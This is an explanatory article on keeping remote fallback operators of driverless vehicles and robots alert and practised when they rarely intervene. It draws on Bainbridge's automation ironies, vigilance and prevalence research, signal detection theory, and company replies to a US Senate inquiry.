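# Keeping remote robot operators alert and skilled when they rarely intervene

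## Why rare interventions leave a fallback operator badly placed

Driverless taxis, self-driving trucks and delivery robots still meet situations their software cannot resolve, so the companies that run them use fallback operators, who help or take control from a distance. An intervention is anything the operator does that changes what the robot does, from answering a question to driving it. Better software means that each robot needs fewer interventions, but it can also mean that the operator waits longer between them, gets less practice, and meets a larger share of awkward cases, since the software now handles the easy ones alone. Psychologists were studying this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before robotaxis existed.

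In an invented example, a remote operator is in the third hour of a quiet night shift and has had no requests from any car since midnight. Then an alert shows that a car has stopped at the end of a residential street and cannot find a way out. The operator has never seen the street, and has to judge from the camera feeds how wide the road is, how steeply the verge slopes and what the long grass might hide.

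Something like the second half of that scene happened in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports, from Tesla's filing with the US road-safety regulator, that a Model Y stopped on a dead-end road and a remote operator then drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. Two earlier filings concern Austin, where remote operators drove one car over a curb into a metal fence in July 2025 and another into a construction barricade in January 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that a safety monitor was behind the wheel both times. None of these accounts lists boredom or lack of practice as a cause. The three crashes also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla does not publish how often its operators drive,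 and crash reports leave out interventions that went well.

The operators' job is more informative than those crashes. Early in 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and those that replied included Tesla and Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks. Tesla wrote that its operators watch a queue of help requests, connect to a car only when the software assigns one, and drive it directly only after every other measure has failed. They can take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph. These restrictions are a sensible way to limit damage, but they also mean that operators drive rarely, and only when nothing else could free the car.

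### Watching, advising and driving

Remote monitoring means watching one or more robots to notice problems without being told. Remote assistance means giving a robot information, approval or a suggested path while its own software still controls its movement. Remote driving means directly controlling a robot's movement from a distance. For robot arms and humanoids, this is usually called direct teleoperation.

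Official definitions are slightly different. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice prompted by an event, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote driving includes somebody who only watches the road, ready to step in at once. The literature uses "teleoperation" inconsistently, so Connected Automated Driving's *Remote driving*, a glossary entry based on the terms of the engineering body SAE, avoids the word. Anyone comparing two companies' intervention figures first has to check what each company counted.

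### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such an arrangement goes wrong. It mainly covers process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may not make a sensible job. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automation and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

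Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and quickly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially gain and timing, meaning how large a correction to make and when to make it. A former expert who has spent a long time watching may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. This person can't anticipate how the process will respond, and so has to make each change and wait to see its effect. If the reading then looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the plant or the last correction is at fault, and correcting earlier corrections adds to the workload.

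Diagnosis also depends on knowledge, which people retrieve efficiently only if they retrieve it often. Bainbridge contrasts this with a subject studied for a school exam and never thought about since. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching alone cannot supply it. She reported a concern that later generations of operators would lack the experience of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had once run them by hand. Robot fleets may now have that first generation of operators. Aurora, for example, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistance staff.

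Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

"Ironies of Automation" cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching. But then somebody must notice when the alarm itself fails, and people do not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even a fully alert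 operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account.

An operator takes over because something has probably gone wrong, so unusual actions will be necessary. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average, but that automation has the opposite effect. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Staff at a plant with frequent alarms get practice during ordinary work, while the owner of a plant that hardly ever fails has to pay for that experience separately.

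Bainbridge also thought the job was a bad one because it was very boring yet carried a lot of responsibility. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual control.

Her own list of remedies is long:

- alarms, with alarms on the alarms if necessary, and displays that show target values
- automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap
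- heavily practised responses for failures that leave little time
- a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is out of the question
- training in general strategies, for faults that nobody has foreseen
- computers that support a human decision-maker instead of replacing one

She advised against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep people attentive, because they would stop trusting it.

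### Attention fades in a shift, skill over months

Bainbridge's argument involves two losses that are easily confused, one of attention and one of skill. Attention fades within a shift and can return after rest, while skill fades over weeks or months without use and returns only with practice. To be ready to intervene, an operator has to be both alert and in practice at the task that may arise.

Loss of alertness and loss of skill need different remedies. An operator who returns from a two-week holiday is rested but further out of practice. May Mobility, another of the companies that answered Senator Markey, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. When one of its staff handles a session poorly, it also builds a simulation of the event for training. The break may restore attention, but it cannot bring back a procedure that the operator hasn't used for months. The simulation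 may do that, but it will not help someone who is struggling to stay alert at the end of a shift.

Whether a company should worry more about operators losing alertness or losing skill depends partly on how it staffs the work. Remote monitoring exposes an operator to both losses. Waymo, the largest of the robotaxi companies in the Senate inquiry by its published trip numbers, uses on-request support, in which operators watch no robot until one sends a help request. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. None of them has to keep the long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge called humanly impossible. But the argument about skill still applies in full. So does Bainbridge's question about the alarm, because an agent who is waiting for requests will not see a car that should have sent one and did not.

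Skill can fade even in an operator who is busy all day. Waymo reports in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially and that staffing will change accordingly, so each agent may answer as many requests as before, but the mix of requests changes. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told the senator that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. Motional gave shares without totals, but an operator who learned the job on parked trucks and stray cones now mostly handles other problems. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) name an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly. They call it the substitution principle, the belief that one can swap a machine into a system without changing anything else. Motional's figures are a small example of why this belief is wrong. Automating one category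 of request left the human with a different job, which needs its own training.

The extreme case is a Waymo tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training, so agents practice with it only when Waymo arranges it. Their first real attempt will be with a car stranded next to fast traffic.

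### Which premises need testing

Bainbridge supported her factual premises unevenly. The half-hour limit rests on experiments with laboratory displays, and it may not hold for people supervising real automation. She cited studies of the difference between experienced and inexperienced plant operators, but none for her claim that experienced operators become like inexperienced ones through disuse. She also didn't say how long this takes, which managers need to know because a skill that lasts six weeks calls for a very different budget from one that lasts two years. For the claim about memory, her paper relies on the example of school examinations.

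She introduced the claim that takeover demands unusual skill with "one can argue", and it is only partly true for robot fleets. Waymo's requests include checks on whether a cabin is clean or occupied, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The hard requests may be a small part of the total, but outsiders cannot tell how small. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

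Bainbridge's operators sat in a control room beside the equipment, whereas a fallback operator sees through cameras and acts through a network. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. The delay matters less to Waymo's agents because they only advise, but it would matter a good deal to a remote driver whose timing has deteriorated, because that driver has to wait for feedback while steering, and the delay makes that feedback late.

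Robots are the easier case in another respect, because many can stop. If no one answers a request, Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull safely off the road by themselves, which is close to Bainbridge's automatic shutdown. She thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, and a stopped robot often gives them some. But the operator can still give a wrong answer, and the software may not catch it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

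Barry Strauch's 2017 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which reuses Bainbridge's title, is the fullest later check on her argument. Strauch, who had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations he discusses, reviewed accidents from the decades after her paper and judged the problems she described still unresolved. In one case, a cruise ship's second mate distrusted the automatic steering, took the wheel and set the ship swinging in ever larger turns, injuring 298 people. But the mate was also unaware of settings the captains had entered before leaving the bridge, and investigators faulted those settings and poor training on the system. The accident resembles the oscillation Bainbridge described when an operator takes over, but it doesn't show that anyone's skill had declined through disuse.

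The closest case to a fallback operator's position is that of the controllers of a pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. They worked hundreds of miles away in Edmonton. Alarms sounded almost at once, so a lapse of attention was not the main problem. For more than 17 hours the controllers mistook the alarms for signs of a harmless break in the flow, and they restarted the pumps twice. The supervisors they called in also misjudged the situation, as Bainbridge had warned could happen when supervisors don't regularly use their knowledge. The staff had trained on simulators, but according to Strauch the training had become routine and did not prepare them for this event.

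Strauch expected the problems to last, because no developer can promise a system free of surprises and the public will therefore want a person available. He also reported that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become rarer as automation spread, which he credited to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. The problems can persist even as accidents become rarer. He chose accidents that illustrate his argument, so they show that these failures happen, but not how often they happen or how much skill an operator loses in a month with few interventions.

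## Listing what the operator does and how often each skill is used

How much of a skill an operator loses depends partly on how long it goes unused, which a company can usually work out from its existing records. The company needs a list of every duty in the job, the skills each duty uses, and how often each operator performs it in live operation. Job titles are a poor guide to an operator's duties, because the seven companies that answered Senator Markey in early 2026 give people with similar titles quite different work.

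### Building the list

Most of the data needed for this list already exists. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens its remote assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility regularly searches a database of interactions for figures on individual agents. Waymo logs every interaction and breaks down its requests by city and time of day. The companies use these records to improve their products, review staff and plan staffing, but could also use them to count how often each operator performs each duty in real operations.

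A log has no entry for a duty that nobody has performed. The list should therefore start from the written procedures and the tools on the operator's screen, and use the log only for counts, including zeros. The table below does this for duties that the companies described to the senator. The skills are inferred from those duties because the companies did not list them.

| Duty | Main skills | Disclosed frequency |
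|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a cabin is clean or occupied (Waymo) | Recognising what an image shows | No count |
| Approving a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes (May Mobility, Motional) | Reading the scene, knowing the traffic rules | No count |
| Suggesting a different path (Motional, Waymo, Zoox) | Judging the available room and what other road users will do | No count |
| Talking to a rider who asks for help (Tesla) | Working out a problem from a description | No count |
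| Nudging a car a short distance forward or back (Tesla) | Judging distance on video | No count |
| Driving a car at up to 10 mph (Tesla) | Steering and braking through delay | "Rare cases", no count |
| Prompting a car onto the shoulder at 2 mph (Waymo) | Choosing the moment to move beside fast traffic, recalling a procedure | Never outside training, as of February 2026 |
| Managing the aftermath of a collision (Waymo) | Following a procedure, dealing with police and the rider | No count |

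Some of these duties need more than one line in the list. Suggesting a path around a parked van on an empty street takes much less judgement than suggesting one through an emergency scene where a police officer is waving cars across a red light. A sensible rule is to split a duty wherever an operator could be good at one part and bad at another.

When a Waymo car resolves its own request before the agent answers, the agent may have studied the scene but never learns whether the answer would have worked. These requests should not count as practice and belong in a separate column.

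Some fallback work never reaches the operator. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, mentions researchers who found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot in online videos of delivery robots. If passers-by regularly free stuck robots, the operator gets less practice at freeing them than the number of stuck robots suggests.

### Judgement, steering and touch

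Remote assistance mainly requires judgement. In an example from Motional, a robotaxi stops in a crowded pickup area and sends its agent a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes into an outer lane to get past the blockage. To choose well, the agent has to understand why the traffic has stopped, what the road rules allow and whether the car can get through in the outer lane.

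The agent does not choose the exact moment to move. Waymo describes a video in which its car held back from a route an agent had suggested, because a cyclist was about to ride into it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. An agent can do this work all day without practising steering, braking or timing.

Operators can still misjudge situations that call for skills they use regularly. In the school-bus case, the Waymo agent wrongly answered the kind of question that assistance staff deal with constantly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two possible explanations, that the agent had no US driving licence or that network delay had made the picture outdated, but established neither.

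Remote driving needs much of the same judgement, plus continuous control despite the network delay. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph, so Tesla's speed limits greatly reduce the problem. Its operators still have to learn how far to steer before they can see the effect, and how to judge speed and distance from flat video without feeling the car move or tilt.

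A one-way delay figure understates the delay a remote driver would face. Motional told the senator's office that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from car to agent and 80 milliseconds back. Motional's agents do not drive, but if they did, the car would respond to their steering at least 380 milliseconds after the scene they were reacting to, not counting their reaction time.

Ordinary driving keeps some of these skills in use. Tesla looks for recruits with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience, and its training includes time behind the wheel. An operator who drives to work practices reading roads and applying traffic rules every day, but can practice steering by delayed video only in real remote drives or simulation. Tesla uses direct remote driving as a last resort, so operators do it less often as the other measures, including the short nudge, work better.

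Waymo's 2 mph tool is hard to classify because its fixed steering angles leave the agent almost nothing to steer. The difficult parts are remembering a procedure that nobody has yet needed and deciding when a stranded car can safely move, so steering practice would help little.

Direct teleoperation of an arm or humanoid has little in common with driving. The operator has to judge depth from video, position a hand or gripper in three dimensions, and tell when it has touched something, often without feeling the contact. The operator also needs to know how objects behave, such as how a cable bends or a box lid sticks. An operator who mostly watches the arm work by itself may get better at spotting failures but get little practice controlling the arm.

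*Genie Centurion* (2025), a paper on training robots through human correction, describes this kind of job, in which the operator steps in when the robot fails or is about to. The operator can rewind the robot to a recent valid state before showing it what to do. A separate module detects completed tasks and requests help when necessary, so the operator has less to supervise. Rewinding gives the operator practice at the step that went wrong, but perhaps less practice at dealing with the effects of the failure. That could matter later in a factory or a home, because rewinding the arm will not put back a part it has dropped.

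Humanoid makers have a financial reason to move away from full manual control. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy*, a page of investor research, reports that one maker, Foundation, thinks a robot working three shifts could need three operators under constant human control. Foundation is therefore building for occasional intervention. Its first fleet is going to a car manufacturer, where a stalled robot can hold up the work before and after it. An operator there may have less time to think than one helping a parked car. Sacra gives no intervention rates.

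Sacra also describes humanoid makers using interventions as training data, and Motional has a similar plan for its agents' reviewed paths. If the training works, the jobs operators practise most will likely be among the first the robots learn to do alone.

### Watching for trouble and waiting for a request

When an operator monitors robots continuously, nothing is wrong most of the time, and the typical error is failing to notice when something goes wrong. Adding robots makes problems harder to notice, even if each robot is reliable. For example, an operator who divides a minute equally among three video feeds can watch each for 20 seconds, but with 20 feeds can watch each for only three seconds. Monitoring gives operators practice at scanning scenes but very little at resolving problems.

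With on-request support, operators don't have to watch the robot continuously, but when a request arrives they haven't seen what led up to it. Someone who had been watching might know that the van ahead stopped two minutes ago with its hazard lights on, while an operator who has just opened the request has to work that out from the current picture. Waymo's interactions typically last only seconds. After a long run of requests where the robot's own proposal was fine, it is also easy to answer carelessly, so the typical error is a hasty or wrong answer.

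Employers may also unintentionally push agents to rush. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional measures successful completion and how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Speed matters to passengers and other drivers, but a company that rewards it should check separately whether agents looked at the scene before approving a plan.

Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that operators in Seoul for Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery service, used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now assigns them a specific task only when a robot needs intervention. Both this article and Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026) report that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Neither article measures how well the operators respond under the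 new arrangement.

A company's description may not make clear which arrangement it uses. Zoox wrote that its remote team monitors its robotaxis, but also that individual staff are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Anyone assessing such an operation should find out what is on the operator's screen between requests, and whether the operator would share the blame for missing a problem that no robot reported.

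### What the published figures leave out

The companies gave Senator Markey several reasons for refusing to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. May Mobility argued that its numbers could mislead because the industry has no standard measures. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not important for understanding how well its software performs, and treated the detailed figures as trade secrets. These arguments about comparing companies or judging software have less force when the question is whether staff get enough practice, since a regulator could compare each operator's record with that company's own training rules.

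The senator's office wanted the figure because it helps show how autonomous the cars are. Even if a rate of requests per mile were published, judging the staff would also require the number of operators and a breakdown by duty.

The share of Motional's interactions that involved unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6%, but a share alone doesn't show how often agents handle these requests. If the total number of interactions stayed the same, obstacle requests became 15 times rarer. If the number of other requests stayed the same, they became about 140 times rarer. If the total grew more than fifteenfold, agents now handle more obstacle requests than before. The letter doesn't show which of these illustrative cases is closest to what happened.

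Baemin has published more, but its best-known figure has a similar problem, because it doesn't show how often operators intervene. Lee reports that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and more than 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously. If the percentage applies to that monthly distance, people are involved in roughly 56 kilometres of travel. That could mean 56 interventions of a kilometre each or 5,600 of ten metres, and the operator's job would be very different in each case.

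Lee also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. But a Baemin operator could still be much busier than at launch, because the robots make many more deliveries. Monthly autonomous distance has grown about 125-fold, from 56 kilometres at the launch in February 2025, and the average order now involves 17% more travel than in March 2025. On those figures, deliveries have grown roughly 107-fold and total interventions about thirteenfold. This is only a rough illustration, since the first month may have been unusually quiet.

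The figures for Serve Robotics, a US company with more than 2,000 sidewalk robots, are even less complete. Citing the company's December 2026 announcement, Rojas reports that a new navigation model cut supervisor interventions by a third and made robots more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places. The article does not give a starting rate or specify whether the cut is per mile or per hour. If it is per mile, a robot travelling 50% faster would need about as many interventions per hour as before. The article's headline also says that remote staff steer Baemin's robots through every crosswalk, but the Korea Times report that Rojas cites does not include this claim.

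### Calculating the gap between real uses

With the right numbers the calculation is simple. Multiplying the number of robots by the events per robot per day gives the daily events for the whole fleet. If the operators share these equally, then:

**average days between real uses per operator = operators ÷ (robots × events per robot per day)**

In a hypothetical fleet of 500 robots and 50 operators, each robot needs direct control once every 100 days. The fleet produces 500 ÷ 100 = 5 of these events a day, so each operator takes direct control about once every 50 ÷ 5 = 10 days. If the software improves so that each robot needs direct control only once every 1,000 days, the fleet produces one event every two days, and each operator takes direct control about once every 100 days.

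The operators haven't changed, and by the usual measures the company is doing better. Whether a gap of 100 days is too long depends on how quickly the skill decays. By the same formula, growth can offset the effect of reliability on the gap, which returns to 10 days if the fleet also grows tenfold and the company hires nobody.

The number of operators must include everyone who might have to perform the duty, not just those on shift. Waymo's published figure of about 70 agents, for example, covers only those on duty at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. On that assumption, Waymo's full roster would be about 300, and using 70 in the formula would make the gap look less than a quarter of its true length.

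If each agent on that invented roster of 300 needs to meet a situation once every 30 days to stay in practice, the fleet has to produce ten cases of it a day. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, so ten cases a day is about one every 57,000 miles. If a situation is rarer than that, the average agent goes more than a month without seeing it.

An average also doesn't show how long some operators have gone without using a skill. If events arrive at random and any operator is equally likely to get the next one, the share of operators who have gone more than *t* days without a real use is e^(−*t*/*G*), where *G* is the average gap. With 50 operators and an average gap of 100 days, about 18 will not have taken direct control for over 100 days, and about 7 for over 200. Those seven are as likely to get the next event as operators who drove last week. A manager therefore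 needs the date of each person's last real use as well as the average.

Operators in a real pool do not share work equally. Waymo sends a request only to an agent certified for that type, so the formula has to use the number of agents certified for each duty. Night staff may also get a different mix of requests from day staff. Research on assigning operators to robots can miss this problem. Robohub's *interactive fleet learning* describes a model in which a few people help whichever robots in a large fleet need it most. The model assumes that all the people share one control policy, so they would all respond to a given situation in the same way. This makes allocating help simpler, but it leaves out any difference between an operator who drove yesterday and one who last drove months ago.

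### How a busy queue hides an idle skill

Suppose each robot in the invented fleet also sends four easy requests a day, such as to confirm that a doorway is clear. That makes 2,000 requests a day, or 40 for each of the 50 operators. Direct-control events across the fleet fell from five a day to one every two days after the software improved.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests per operator per day | 40 | 40 |
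| All events per operator per day | 40.1 | 40.01 |
| Direct-control share of all events | about 1 in 400 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| Average gap between direct-control events, per operator | 10 days | 100 days |

A supervisor who looks only at workload will not notice when operators stop using a skill. Average handling time and the share of correct answers will also barely change, because most requests are easy. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This protects well against overload, but it cannot detect an unused skill.

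The easy requests also make the gap longer, because the company needs 50 operators to handle them, and those 50 then share direct-control events that come up once every two days. If the easy requests also became ten times rarer and the company cut its roster to five, each operator would again take direct control every 10 days on average. But five people can barely keep one seat filled around the clock, so a second robot in trouble would have to wait.

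A less drastic choice is to reserve direct control for a smaller group. If ten of the 50 operators handle all of it, each will use it every 20 days on average after the software improves, instead of every 100 days. The drawback is that only about two of them will be on duty at any time. Waymo has a group of this kind, the Event Response Team, whose senior agents handle collisions and other complex events. Waymo also reserves the 2 mph tool for that team, but restricting it to fewer people cannot give them real experience with it, because no car has needed it yet.

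## Estimating how attention falls during a watch

Intervention logs can't show whether an operator who has been watching screens for an hour would still notice a robot drifting towards the kerb. Estimates of how far attention falls come mostly from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection or rise in response time as a person keeps watching for rare signals. This research indicates how early in a watch the decline tends to appear and what makes it worse, though no experiment gives a percentage that a company can copy into a staffing plan. It also provides a way to distinguish an operator who no longer recognises problems from one who has become reluctant to report them.

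### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar observers were missing German submarines. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. In Mackworth's simplified version of the job, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. About a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the observer had to report it. These signals made up about one movement in 150.

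Mackworth found that observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to the US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993). Many later experiments produced the same pattern. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field.

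The early drop matters when a manager sets the length of a watch. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator detects 90% of problems at the start, 80% after half an hour and 78% after two hours, with a steady fall between these points, and that every new watch starts at 90% again. Average detection is then 80.5% over a two-hour watch, 82.3% over one hour and 86.7% over 20 minutes. Halving the two-hour watch raises average detection by only 1.8 percentage points, because most of the loss comes in the first half-hour.

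Curves like this describe groups. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that one person's results rarely follow the smooth curve, and that some studies find no decline at all. A figure from the literature may be reasonable for planning across a team, but it doesn't reliably predict how any one operator will perform.

### What makes the decline steeper

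Observers detect strong signals more often than faint ones, and more consistently throughout a watch. Longer signals are also easier to detect, though the benefit of extra duration levels off at about four seconds. An operator is therefore more likely to notice a robot that has stopped than one that clips a kerb and carries on. The stopped robot stays on the screen, so an operator who overlooks it at first can still find it a minute later, whereas the clipped kerb may be visible for only a second or two.

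The rate of events also has a large effect. An event is anything the observer has to inspect, whether or not it turns out to be a signal, such as each movement of Mackworth's pointer. More frequent events make people slower and less accurate, and steepen the decline, even when the proportion of signals stays constant. Irregular timing also worsens performance because the observer can't rest between events. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) put the threshold for a demanding task at about 40 events a minute, and note that a decline can appear within five minutes if the task is hard enough. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe a task that produces a decline in only three minutes. Images appear for 0.8 seconds each, and the observer looks for the occasional one that lasts 1.12 seconds.

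Robot video doesn't arrive as separate events, so a manager can count the operator's checks instead. An operator who looks at every feed once a minute makes 20 checks a minute with 20 feeds and 40 with 40. Comparing these rates with the laboratory boundary gives only a rough guide, because the boundary comes from much simpler displays.

Uncertainty about when and where a signal will appear also lowers performance. When people can't predict where a signal will appear, they look more at the places where signals have been most likely. An operator who knows that robots get stuck at one crossing will probably watch the feed from that crossing closely and neglect the others.

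Experiments with several displays gave conflicting results. In one, the performance of people monitoring three displays at once declined from the first signal. In a separate series, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. So if a company tests its operators at the start and end of a shift and finds no difference, it still hasn't shown that they monitor well, because they may have been missing problems the whole time.

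The effect of memory load is harder to interpret. Some tasks show the observer everything needed for the judgement, such as two lines whose lengths must be compared. Others require comparison with a remembered standard, such as how far from the kerb a robot normally travels. Researchers long reported a steeper decline when people had to rely on memory. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, tested this with 57 students, who looked at pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes and responded to 40 targets among 1,200 trials. The memory version produced a steeper decline only when the researchers counted late answers as misses. Remembering the standard seems to have slowed the students more than it reduced their accuracy. Such a delay would matter much more when a robot is moving towards a hazard than when it has stopped.

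### People miss rare targets even when fresh

Operators can also miss problems simply because problems are rare, even during a short watch. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

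Mackworth's signal disappeared almost immediately, whereas the image in a prevalence experiment usually stays until the searcher dismisses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) stresses this difference. Searchers in these experiments have time to look properly but still miss targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading account in which two thresholds shift when targets are rare, so that people want more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner.

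On-request support removes the long watch but probably not the prevalence effect. An operator who approves a robot's proposed manoeuvres, nearly all of them sound, is searching for a rare fault in a scene that stays on the screen. If one proposal in 100 were bad, an operator in the invented fleet who answers 40 easy requests a day would see a bad one every two and a half days on average. Rest would not make bad proposals more common, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent the effect.

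Feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's task, but it can strengthen the prevalence effect, because people who are repeatedly told there was nothing to find learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which the effect appeared only when participants got feedback. In a mammogram-reading task, however, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report something. Telling operators after every approval that all went well could therefore do harm, while reviewing missed faults might help.

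The prevalence effect may overlap with the vigilance decrement, because people may miss rare targets partly through mind-wandering, as they do during a long watch. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the extra misses at the lower rate. The result depends on self-reports, and a 10% rate is far higher than most fleets would see.

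### Seeing less or reporting less

An operator who reports fewer problems late in a shift may have become worse at recognising them, or may now want more proof before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence of a problem, and that real problems give more on average than harmless events, though the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, written *c*, is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to report, measured from the midpoint between the averages, so a higher *c* means the observer is more reluctant to report.

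The calculation needs the hit rate *H*, which is the share of real signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The table applies the formulas to an invented operator.

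| | Start of watch | Later in watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | about 2.9 | about 2.7 |
| Criterion (*c*) | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |

Most of the 15-percentage-point drop in this operator's hits reflects caution. A higher criterion alone would have lowered hits to 78%, while lower sensitivity alone would have lowered them to 88% and raised false alarms to 6%. A manager who looked only at hits might wrongly conclude that the operator can no longer tell a stuck robot from one that is waiting to cross.

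More caution can be a reasonable response to experience. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that observers at first expect too many signals, then cut their reports until these roughly match the true number. Whether that is sensible depends on what mistakes cost. In the simplest version of the theory, an observer should report an event when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, where:

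**β = (non-signals ÷ signals) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

If one event in 1,000 is a real problem and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 999 and the operator should report almost nothing. If a miss is instead 1,000 times as bad, β is about 1 and the operator should report anything that looks more like a problem than not. An operator who has learned how rare problems are, but not how serious a miss is, will report too few problems.

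Companies will find it hard to measure these quantities from real events. If an operator makes no false alarms in either half of a shift, an analyst would enter the same small value for both halves, because the formula can't use zero. The estimated false-alarm rate then can't fall. If hits drop from 90% to 75%, the calculated sensitivity falls by 0.6, even if the operator has only become more cautious. There may also be too few real problems to show whether performance has changed. An operator who catches 18 out of 20 problems early in shifts and 15 out of 20 later has the same hit rates of 90% and 75%, but a difference of three could easily be chance. This is one reason to consider planted test events.

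### The dispute over sensitivity

Since researchers began measuring sensitivity, they have disagreed about whether it falls during a watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers only became more cautious, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s reviewers mostly sided with Broadbent and Gregory, and thought sensitivity fell only in tasks that combined a high event rate with a load on memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses in most of them, including many with a low event rate or no load on memory.

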